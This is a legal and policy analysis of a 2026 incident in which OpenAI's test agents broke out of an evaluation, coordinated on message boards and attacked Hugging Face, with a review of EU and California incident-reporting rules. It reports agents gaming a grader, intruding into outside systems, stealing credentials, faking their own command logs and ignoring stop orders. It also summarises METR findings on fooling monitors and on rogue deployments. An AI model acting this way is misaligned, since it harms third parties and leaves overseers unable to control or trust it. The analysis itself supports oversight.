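| 8 July | Agents get onto the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

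The decision of 27 June looks worst in hindsight, because the responders had already worked out that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach the rest of the network, and the break-in was still two weeks away. OpenAI had a second chance when the server failed. It blocked the flaw, reported it to the server's manufacturer and restarted the tests within two days, but it did not deal with the agents' search for a way out, and they found another one almost at once. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' messages were.

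OpenAI also learned of the attack after Hugging Face did. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer and asked whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned agents tampering with OpenAI's own network. OpenAI did not realise that the attacker was probably its own test until 20 July, when the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

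The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. Less than 13 hours after reaching the first worker, they had administrator access across several computing clusters. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but it never reached a product. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

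### What the agents were after

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents on the message board sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on the unreleased model, and the other 5%, about 35 agents, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

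Most of them had tasks that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's own testing. Those tasks are 198 of ExploitGym's 898, but they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that serve as proof of success. But they expected an automated grader to check whether they had obtained the codes by the permitted method, so one agent began assigning hundreds of others to work on ways to fool it. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and its main purpose was to learn how the grader operated. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built a check on how the codes were obtained, so the agents could have submitted them and passed.

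OpenAI explains the agents' behavior a little differently, as an attempt to find the solutions online. The difference matters for prevention, because removing the answers from the internet would have done little to stop agents that were mainly trying to deceive a grader.

The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. Over 90% of those that had been on the board for some hours joined in anyway, partly because they were inclined to help the others. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the faked entries METR saw were small trials. A regulator that relies on a developer's logs would still have to consider that the model may have edited them.

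METR's account has its own limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions and could redact non-public information. The investigators had six days to cover an enormous amount of text, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit, so the only detailed account of OpenAI's decision of 27 June comes from the company itself.

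### What the training rewarded

OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to training that sometimes rewarded a model for getting the right result by improper means. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found the hidden original, copied it, and received full credit. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no button for that. The agent took administrator rights over its machine and changed the time directly, and training rewarded this too. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over at least one of the training runs behind the unreleased model.

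OpenAI had also trained the model to persist at long tasks and to cooperate with other agents through an official tool. Customers want both qualities. OpenAI suspects that the training in cooperation carried over to unofficial channels. Agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a problem and the harder the problem was.

The report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed an unusual combination of events. That description is fair for the scale of the attack but less fair for the conduct behind it, because agents had been leaving each other notes and getting onto the internet since May.

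When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in early experiments. So its customers were much better protected than its own research network. Six months earlier, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) had described how companies often run models internally with fewer safeguards and give them access that customers' models never get, such as permission to start training runs.

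After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three similar intrusions into real systems, Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* reported. In those cases, an evaluation partner had connected the models to the internet by mistake. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a developer that relied on 500 runs before release, like the one in the earlier example, would have had about a 1% chance of seeing even one such intrusion.

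### Whether the AI Act applied

If OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market by the time of the incident, it already had to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks under Article 55, and testing the model with its safeguards off did not make it a different model. Only about 35 of the agents, a small minority, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but one executed commands on a Hugging Face machine and another copied private data into a public dataset. The Commission could not yet enforce the Article 55 duties in July.

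The unreleased model is the hard case because OpenAI could invoke two exemptions in Article 2. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built and used specifically for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development" from the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market or enters service.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from Apollo Research, interprets the first exemption narrowly. The words "sole purpose" exclude from the exemption any model that has another use, and recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. A company that trains a model to be more persistent is probably learning how to build a better product, even if it never sells that model.

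Article 2(8) fits the incident better. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the think tank CEP, interprets it as exempting testing before market entry, and a cybersecurity test of an unreleased model is a very clear example. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial that a provider conducts outside the laboratory to gather data on a system's intended purpose. Although the incident involved Hugging Face's real servers, OpenAI had not planned such a trial there.

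#### When internal use counts as placing on the market

Even if no exemption applied, the model would still have to fall within the Act's scope. The Act covers an AI system once its provider puts it into service, including "for own use in the Union". For a general-purpose model, Article 2 mentions only placing it on the market. On a literal reading, a company could use its most capable model for years without any duty under Article 55, provided it never let anyone else use it.

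Pistillo's best argument against this reading is based on recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Developers nearly always do this when they use a model internally, since a model without tools can't do much work. Pistillo adds that the literal reading would be absurd, because the Act would cover a modest, specialised system that a company uses internally but not one built on its most capable model.

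The same recital, however, exempts "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others, as long as they don't affect people's rights.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe when this exception does not apply. According to the law firm Freshfields, their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If the Californian developer doesn't release its newest model but uses it to write most of the software behind a chatbot that it sells in Europe, the model is probably covered. It probably isn't covered if three researchers use it only to study how models plan.

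OpenAI's model falls somewhere between these examples. A small number of employees used it for internal research, but there is no public information on whether it also contributed to commercial models, for instance by producing their training data. METR did not investigate this, and OpenAI redacted some of the detail on how it had trained and used the model. If a product depended on the model, OpenAI would have had trouble calling it purely internal.

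Location could also matter, because own use has to take place in the Union and OpenAI is a Californian company. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment EU AI Act* argues that the Act can also apply when a system runs abroad but staff in the EU use its output. For the second half of the Commission's test, lawyers could point to the Hugging Face users whose exposed passwords the agents exploited, some of whom may live in Europe. The guidelines don't address whether an unintended effect can make an internal process one that "affects" people's rights. They are also not binding, as the Commission acknowledges, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

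Based on the public facts, the unreleased model more likely than not fell outside the Act. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed to the same gap for the duty to report incidents.

#### What the Code adds

OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to judge a model's systemic risks acceptable before they continue developing or using it, as well as before releasing it. OpenAI faced such a decision on 27 June, when it had to choose whether to let the run continue. If the commitment covered the unreleased model, OpenAI should have based that choice on a documented judgement about risk, and perhaps not on the advice of whoever was on call.

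But the Code cannot extend Article 55 to models that the article does not cover. A developer has duties while it is still building a model for the EU market, but Pistillo warns that it doesn't follow that the same duties apply to a model not meant for that market. The detailed Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so the main document for a model that stays inside the company is the general Safety and Security Framework, as Kwon and Casper note.

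This creates a poor incentive. A developer preparing a model for sale must test it, bring in outside evaluators and justify its decision to the AI Office. If it keeps a more capable model for its own researchers, it may have to do none of this, even though that model probably has fewer safeguards and better access to the company's systems.

### Three views of the gap

The Commission says it will decide case by case whether a developer's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market. It told MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, that internal use such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic might count. This approach follows from guidelines that depend on what a company uses a model for. But a developer needs to know before a test whether it has to assess the risks, and a case-by-case decision may come only after something has gone wrong.

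Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called the reply "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it interprets the exemption for testing. If the exemption is so broad that the Act cannot deal with a model that breaks out of its test environment, legislators should amend the Act. Lagodinsky thinks the danger begins with "technological availability", meaning when the technology exists, regardless of when the public gets access.

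Risto Uuk, who heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world.

Uuk's view fits the purpose of the Act better than its text. A law about systemic risk would be strange if it ignored an actual attack by an advanced model. An exemption for testing might well end when the test environment fails, but the duties in Article 55 would still depend on a provider having placed the model on the market. That requires supplying the model to someone in the course of business, and OpenAI didn't supply anything to Hugging Face.

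Lagodinsky's approach is therefore the safer one. The guidelines could settle some cases quickly, for example by stating that a model counts as placed on the market once it helps to build a commercial model. But they could hardly cover a pure research model without contradicting recital 97. To cover such models, legislators would have to change the trigger.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some exemption, because developers produce many intermediate versions of a model during training and a full risk assessment for each would be impractical. A burdensome rule could also discourage tests like ExploitGym. But a narrower duty could apply to any model above the compute threshold that has tools and a possible route to other networks, whatever its owner plans to do with it. In OpenAI's case, this duty would have covered the tests but not a model that only answers questions.

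### Internal use in SB 53

California's SB 53 avoids the problem of the market because it also applies to models that no customer has used. It requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk of a model used internally "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which closely matches the events of July. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for the unreleased model, but it puts the model on the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model may well be above California's compute threshold.

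| What a developer does with a large model | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares it for sale | Duties begin during development, though Article 2(8) makes their extent before release uncertain | Framework applies |
| Uses it to build a product, without selling it | Probably covered, under the Commission's guidelines | Framework and summaries to the state |
| Uses it only for research | Disputed, and probably exempt if the research is purely scientific | Framework and summaries to the state |
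| Sells it | Fully covered | Framework, plus a public transparency report |

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The EU does not require regular reports of this kind for models that stay inside a company.

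Quarterly summaries would not have helped much in July. If OpenAI had sent one on 30 June and the next on 30 September, the state could have waited twelve weeks to read about agents that got onto the internet on 8 July. A summary also contains only what the developer has assessed. OpenAI's leaders were not yet aware of the message board's significance in early July, so a summary written then might not have mentioned it.

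Kwon and Casper find further weaknesses in SB 53. Developers must review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define the word. If only a few employees use a model but it runs as thousands of agents, its use could be limited by one measure and extensive by another. The state receives neither the underlying test data nor a list of the models a company is running, and it has no independent way to verify a summary. The statute also does not specify which changes to an internal model require an update between reports, though a company can retrain such a model every week.

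Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site. They also argue that outsiders hear about problems with a product from its users, but get no such reports from internal use. The public did find out about the July attack, but that was because the agents hit another company, which noticed and said so. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's network, where they also seized administrator rights, no outsider could have raised the alarm.

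The state could still act if a large developer broke its own framework. If the developer has committed in its framework to halt any test in which a model gets around its isolation, letting a run continue after an alert like that of 27 June is a violation. The same decision is probably lawful if the developer has committed only to "monitor and respond as appropriate". The harm described in OpenAI's report is far below $1 billion, but like the architecture firm's lost drawings, the incident is evidence the developer would have to weigh in its next assessment.

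### What METR found inside four companies

Outsiders can assess how developers use their own models, as METR did shortly before the attack. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results.

METR looked for conditions that could lead to a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

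The judgement about motive came mostly from how agents behaved on hard tasks, where they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. The July agents fit this description well, because they broke into another company to pass a test.

METR also examined whether monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had been able to read the researcher's notes, as it can read a model's reasoning. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That holds only if the company reads the reasoning. In the spring,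 OpenAI had such monitoring mainly for employees' use of coding agents and much less for research tests, where the July agents were running.

Events bore out most of the May findings. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment from the start, but it had not approved the message board or the attack, and it did not know about the attack for over a week. It regained control once it made a serious effort. On 20 July it disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of models. Six days later it found one more version still running. A half-hearted attempt in early July had been much less effective, and the agents were communicating again within three days of the repair.

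METR argues that assessing a whole company at intervals suits this kind of risk better than assessing each model when it goes on sale. The EU's Model Report takes the per-model approach, while California's quarterly summary is closer to the company-wide one but involves no outside assessor. The four companies gave METR access voluntarily and could decline next time. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to let outsiders examine a model that it uses only internally.

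## Which loss-of-control incidents must be reported

Outsiders have no right to examine a model that a developer uses only internally, so authorities depend largely on companies to report incidents. Three sets of rules require such reports.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | What triggers the duty | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems (AI Act, Articles 26(5) and 73) | The provider; a deployer must also pass on what it finds | The market surveillance authority; a deployer informs the provider first | A serious incident; for deployers, also reason to think the system may create a risk | Provider: within 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Deployer: immediately for an incident, without undue delay for a risk |
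| General-purpose models with systemic risk (AI Act, Article 55(1)(c); Code of Practice, Commitment 9) | The model's provider | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| SB 53 | Any frontier developer, large or small | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |

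The high-risk rules will apply to uses such as hiring and lending only from 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus changed the rules so that providers report incidents to the AI Office if it has exclusive competence over the high-risk system, as the law firm Abreu Advogados explains in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

Only the Code sets deadlines in days for models. Meta, which refused to sign it, must report "without undue delay" and can dispute what that means. A signatory's deadline starts when it becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Code, the signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within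 60 days of resolving the incident.

The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to data breach notices under the GDPR, which do not automatically lead to sanctions.

### The EU definition depends on harm

To count as serious under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an event must be an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", in the words quoted by DLA Piper (2025), and must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

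- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Loss of control is not on the list. If a model copies itself to another company's server and then does nothing, humans may have lost control of it under the Code's definition, but whether the event is a serious incident depends on what else it led to. Even a credit-scoring system that works as intended can cause a serious incident if it unlawfully rejects people because of their ethnic origin. The bank analyst who found three times as many rejections in two immigrant neighbourhoods may have found such an incident.

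This trigger fits poorly with the duty's purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns high-risk systems, describes reporting as an "early warning system" for harmful patterns. A report due only after someone has been harmed can warn others but comes too late for the first victim.

The definition also refers to an AI system, while Article 55 applies to providers of models. The difference matters little for an agent, because a model with tools and an interface is a system. It matters more when someone steals a model's parameters, because no system has malfunctioned and the theft itself may not have caused any of the four harms.

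The Code appears to fill that gap, because its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". But its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. On a strict reading, the deadline therefore applies only to breaches that also lead to one of the four harms. On a looser reading, it also applies to cyberattacks that cause none of those harms, because the drafters would probably not have given cyberattacks their own deadline unless they considered them serious incidents in themselves. The Commission's guidelines support the looser reading but are not binding, as Fischer and Presta (2026), of the Center for European Policy Analysis, note in *AI Goes Off Script*.

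### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 has its own list, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
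- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The third kind covers even minor injuries but not financial loss. If a warehouse robot that runs on a frontier model ignores an order to stop and breaks a worker's finger, the developer probably has to report it. If an agent ignores the same order and destroys data worth $900 million without injuring anyone, the incident is not of the third kind, and the damage is too small to count as a catastrophe.

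The fourth kind of incident is the only one that requires no harm, but among other conditions, the model must deceive its developer. An agent that tells the French retailer it has stopped and then carries on does not qualify, because it has deceived only a user. By contrast, the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes evading the control of a "developer or user".

The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception. If researchers build a test to see whether a model will disable its monitor, and it does, the developer does not have to report the result. The exception does not apply if the model disables its monitor during a maths test. The developer must still judge whether the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and SB 53 gives no measure for that.

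According to Fischer and Presta, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition, set a 72-hour deadline, and take effect at the start of 2027. They find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such events. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's AI task force announced in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process. If that process becomes at least as strict as California's, SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with the federal rules instead.

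### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its test had probably caused the attack on Hugging Face, and disclosed this publicly the next day. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that, according to EU officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. If that briefing counts as a report, OpenAI met even the Code's five-day deadline, which would have expired on 25 July. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office later judged the disclosure insufficient.

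Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare), conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta consider the question unclear and write that the definition arguably would not cover the attack, because the attack led to none of the four harms. They link to the Lawfare article for this, although its summary states the opposite conclusion about this incident.

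OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and Hugging Face's losses may not amount to serious harm to property. It could add that most of the agents ran on a model it had never released, which Article 55 may not have covered.

The argument about unreleased models does not apply to the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had placed that model on the EU market. The agents may also have caused an infringement of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, if the data they took or exposed included personal data about people in the EU. The part of the definition that covers such infringements does not require the harm to be serious.

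A duty to report therefore probably existed if the agents obtained personal data, but is doubtful otherwise. This is an odd test for whether a regulator hears about hundreds of agents breaking into a company, since the agents did not choose the files for the personal data in them and a developer may need weeks to find out what the files contained. OpenAI had signed the Code, which explicitly covers cyberattacks, so reporting was the safer choice either way.

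In California, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of incident reportable under the law are easy to rule out, because nobody was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth is harder to rule out. The agents had taken administrator control of an internal server, and some had faked entries in the records of their own commands. SB 53 excludes deceptive behaviour only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, although Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit attacks on software with known flaws, so the exclusion probably does not cover agents that deceived OpenAI itself.

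The remaining condition is that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could point out that the faked entries METR saw were small trials and that the agents were trying to pass a test. An opponent could answer that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that evading a developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. Cal OES's view is defensible, but the statute did not require it. Senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and OpenAI's leaders have since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

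### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it a case of misalignment. According to TNW, Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew about it weeks before they said anything.

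It is not certain that OpenAI filed a report. TNW and PYMNTS both say the Commission received one, but both cite Reuters, so they do not confirm each other. TNW names Thomas Regnier as the Commission spokesperson who confirmed receipt. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. Reuters' account is more specific, but the Commission would not give a date for the filing.

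The case for a duty to report is weak under Article 3(49). Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. The wiki's owner could argue that thousands of unwanted posts damaged the site, but wikis keep old versions of their pages, and this one was dormant. The five-day deadline for cyberattacks also fits poorly, since wikis are edited collectively and posting on one need not involve breaking in. TNW concludes that a model behaving in ways nobody intended, with no concrete consequence, "has no obvious reporting clock".

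Any argument for a duty to report the wiki would have to start from the purpose of Article 55. Agents that set up a channel outside the company's network and use it for two months are a plain example of the loss of control that the Code requires providers to assess. On this reading, "relevant information about serious incidents" could include events that help to explain a later incident, and the messages on the wiki would be relevant to the attack in July. This stretches the text, though, because it would require a report on an event that was not itself a serious incident. OpenAI would more naturally include the wiki in its report on Hugging Face, if the two were connected, because the Code requires reports to cover patterns that a signatory can reasonably connect to the incident, including data on near misses.

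If a duty did exist, the missing date would matter, because a company whose leaders had known for weeks would find it hard to show that it had reported within either five or fifteen days.

Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the wiki either. Moving a conversation to an outside website may keep the developer from monitoring it, but it is not obviously a deceptive technique, and no one was hurt.

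### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download ready-made software. In September, independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the exploit attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

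Euractiv presents this as a failure to report an incident under EU rules, but acknowledges that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be. If OpenAI's account is right, there was clearly nothing to report, because anyone may download public software. Even if the researchers' account is right, the attempt failed and so did not lead to any of the four harms. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly. That seems likely, but a narrow interpretation is also the most natural one for a failed attempt.

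OpenAI's reply would be weaker if there had been harm. Under the Code, a signatory has to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so being unable to confirm this does not exempt it from reporting. A company might also be unable to confirm an event because it no longer has the records. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent back to whoever runs it.

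Researchers outside the company revealed both the wiki and RubyGems incidents. The Code partly covers such cases by requiring signatories to look for incidents in media reports, social media posts and research papers as well as in their own logs. But if a company learns of an incident from a newspaper, its report no longer gives the regulator early warning.

### A bank's agent that ignores a stop

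Suppose a bank uses an agent to ask its office suppliers for missing invoices. An employee notices that the agent is emailing the wrong suppliers and tells it to stop. It sends 60 more emails over the next ten minutes, until a technician disconnects it. The suppliers delete the emails, and nobody loses money.

The bank does not have to report this incident under the AI Act. Asking for invoices is not a high-risk use, so Articles 26 and 73 do not apply. The model's developer does not have to report it under Article 55, because no harm occurred, and it may never learn of the event. SB 53 does not bind the bank, because the bank has not trained a frontier model. The developer does not have to report under SB 53 either, because nobody was injured and the agent disobeyed its user without deceiving the developer. Separate EU rules for the financial sector require banks to report major IT incidents,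 but 60 unwanted emails do not count as a major incident.

The answer could change from December 2027 if the agent assessed loan applicants instead. The system would then be high-risk, and Article 26 would require the bank to report a possible risk even if no harm had occurred. A failed attempt to stop the agent could well meet that test if the agent was rejecting applicants at the time, but might not if it was sorting documents. Of the three sets of rules, this duty comes closest to requiring the company that saw a near miss to report it.

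The bank can still voluntarily tell the developer about the incident with the invoice agent. Signatories of the Code must make such reports easier by telling users about any direct reporting channels. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require the company that runs a large model to report interference with a shutdown instruction, but would not require the bank to tell that company what had happened.

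### Near misses and overload

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". GovAI's brief recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends that the most serious cases be independently investigated and that developers share what they learn with one another, neither of which the EU requires.

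The events before the Hugging Face attack are the best argument for requiring near misses to be reported. OpenAI's responders had traced the agents' misuse of the internal server by 27 June. If that misuse had been a reportable near miss with a five-day deadline, the report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before the break-in. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. A near-miss rule would therefore need a short deadline to help prevent an attack like this one.

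Even a prompt report might have achieved little at the AI Office, which could not yet enforce the duty. But someone senior at OpenAI would presumably have had to approve the report, and so would have looked at the agents' messages sooner.

The main objection is that regulators would receive too many reports to read. Suppose one developer's customers sent a million stop requests a day and models ignored 1% of them, which is near the lower end of the failure rates in the ShutdownMod tests. A rule that covered every failure would produce 10,000 reports a day. With only a few people to read them, an agency might miss the one about an agent taking over a server among thousands about late emails. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and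 Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an AI industry brief, likewise emphasises getting "actionable information" to the right people.

It is also difficult to decide which incidents count. In 2026 an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government, according to Hoefer. It was hardly a near catastrophe, and an official who ranked reports by possible damage would probably put it last. But its cause resembles that of the attack in the UK AISI test, where a model treated real outsiders as part of an exercise.

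Overload is a good reason not to report every failure individually, but it doesn't justify leaving near misses unreported. Developers could send monthly totals for routine failures and individual reports for a short list of events, such as an agent reaching an outside network without permission, tampering with its logs or continuing after a confirmed order to stop. The Code already allows "individual or aggregate data on near misses", though only as part of a report on a serious incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that earlier proposals for such systems had conflicting designs and goals, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed when each design is appropriate.

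Without some protection for developers that report, a near-miss rule could discourage the monitoring it depends on. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more near misses than a careless one, and will look worse if anyone compares the totals. GovAI proposes pilot "safe harbor" schemes, which would give companies some legal protection when they report early and candidly.

Companies that decide for themselves do not always report quickly. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The Code's staged reports would suit such a case, because a signatory can send the information it has and record what is still unknown.

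### What California has received

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of risks from internal use. The public does not know how many incident reports, if any, Cal OES has received. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and Cal OES has said only that the Hugging Face attack did not require a report.

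Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of incident reports would not show whether companies are complying, because they could be ignoring the law or could have had no incidents that meet its definition.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymised and combined information, and will leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If it covers only one or two incidents, readers may easily guess which company was involved, so Cal OES may have to omit most of the details that other developers could learn from.

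## Who enforces the rules

In the EU, only the European Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems. In California, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53.

### The first moves against OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before it could compel them to answer. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies briefed the Commission before making their public announcements. It also reports that on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, an official said it might follow up "more formally" on those briefings. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* that "we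 learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true if the Commission did not pass the briefings on to Parliament.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that each was titled "Simple request for information", and that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Most reports put the number of recipients at more than 30, but that figure seems to be for the copyright questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how these developers stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how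 they monitor a model after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not receive the first information requests, which the AI Office sent in August. Those went mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the office (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic were. Both had received requests by October, after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Virkkunen then confirmed in an interview that the Commission had demanded information from both companies and from several Chinese ones (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026).

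In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

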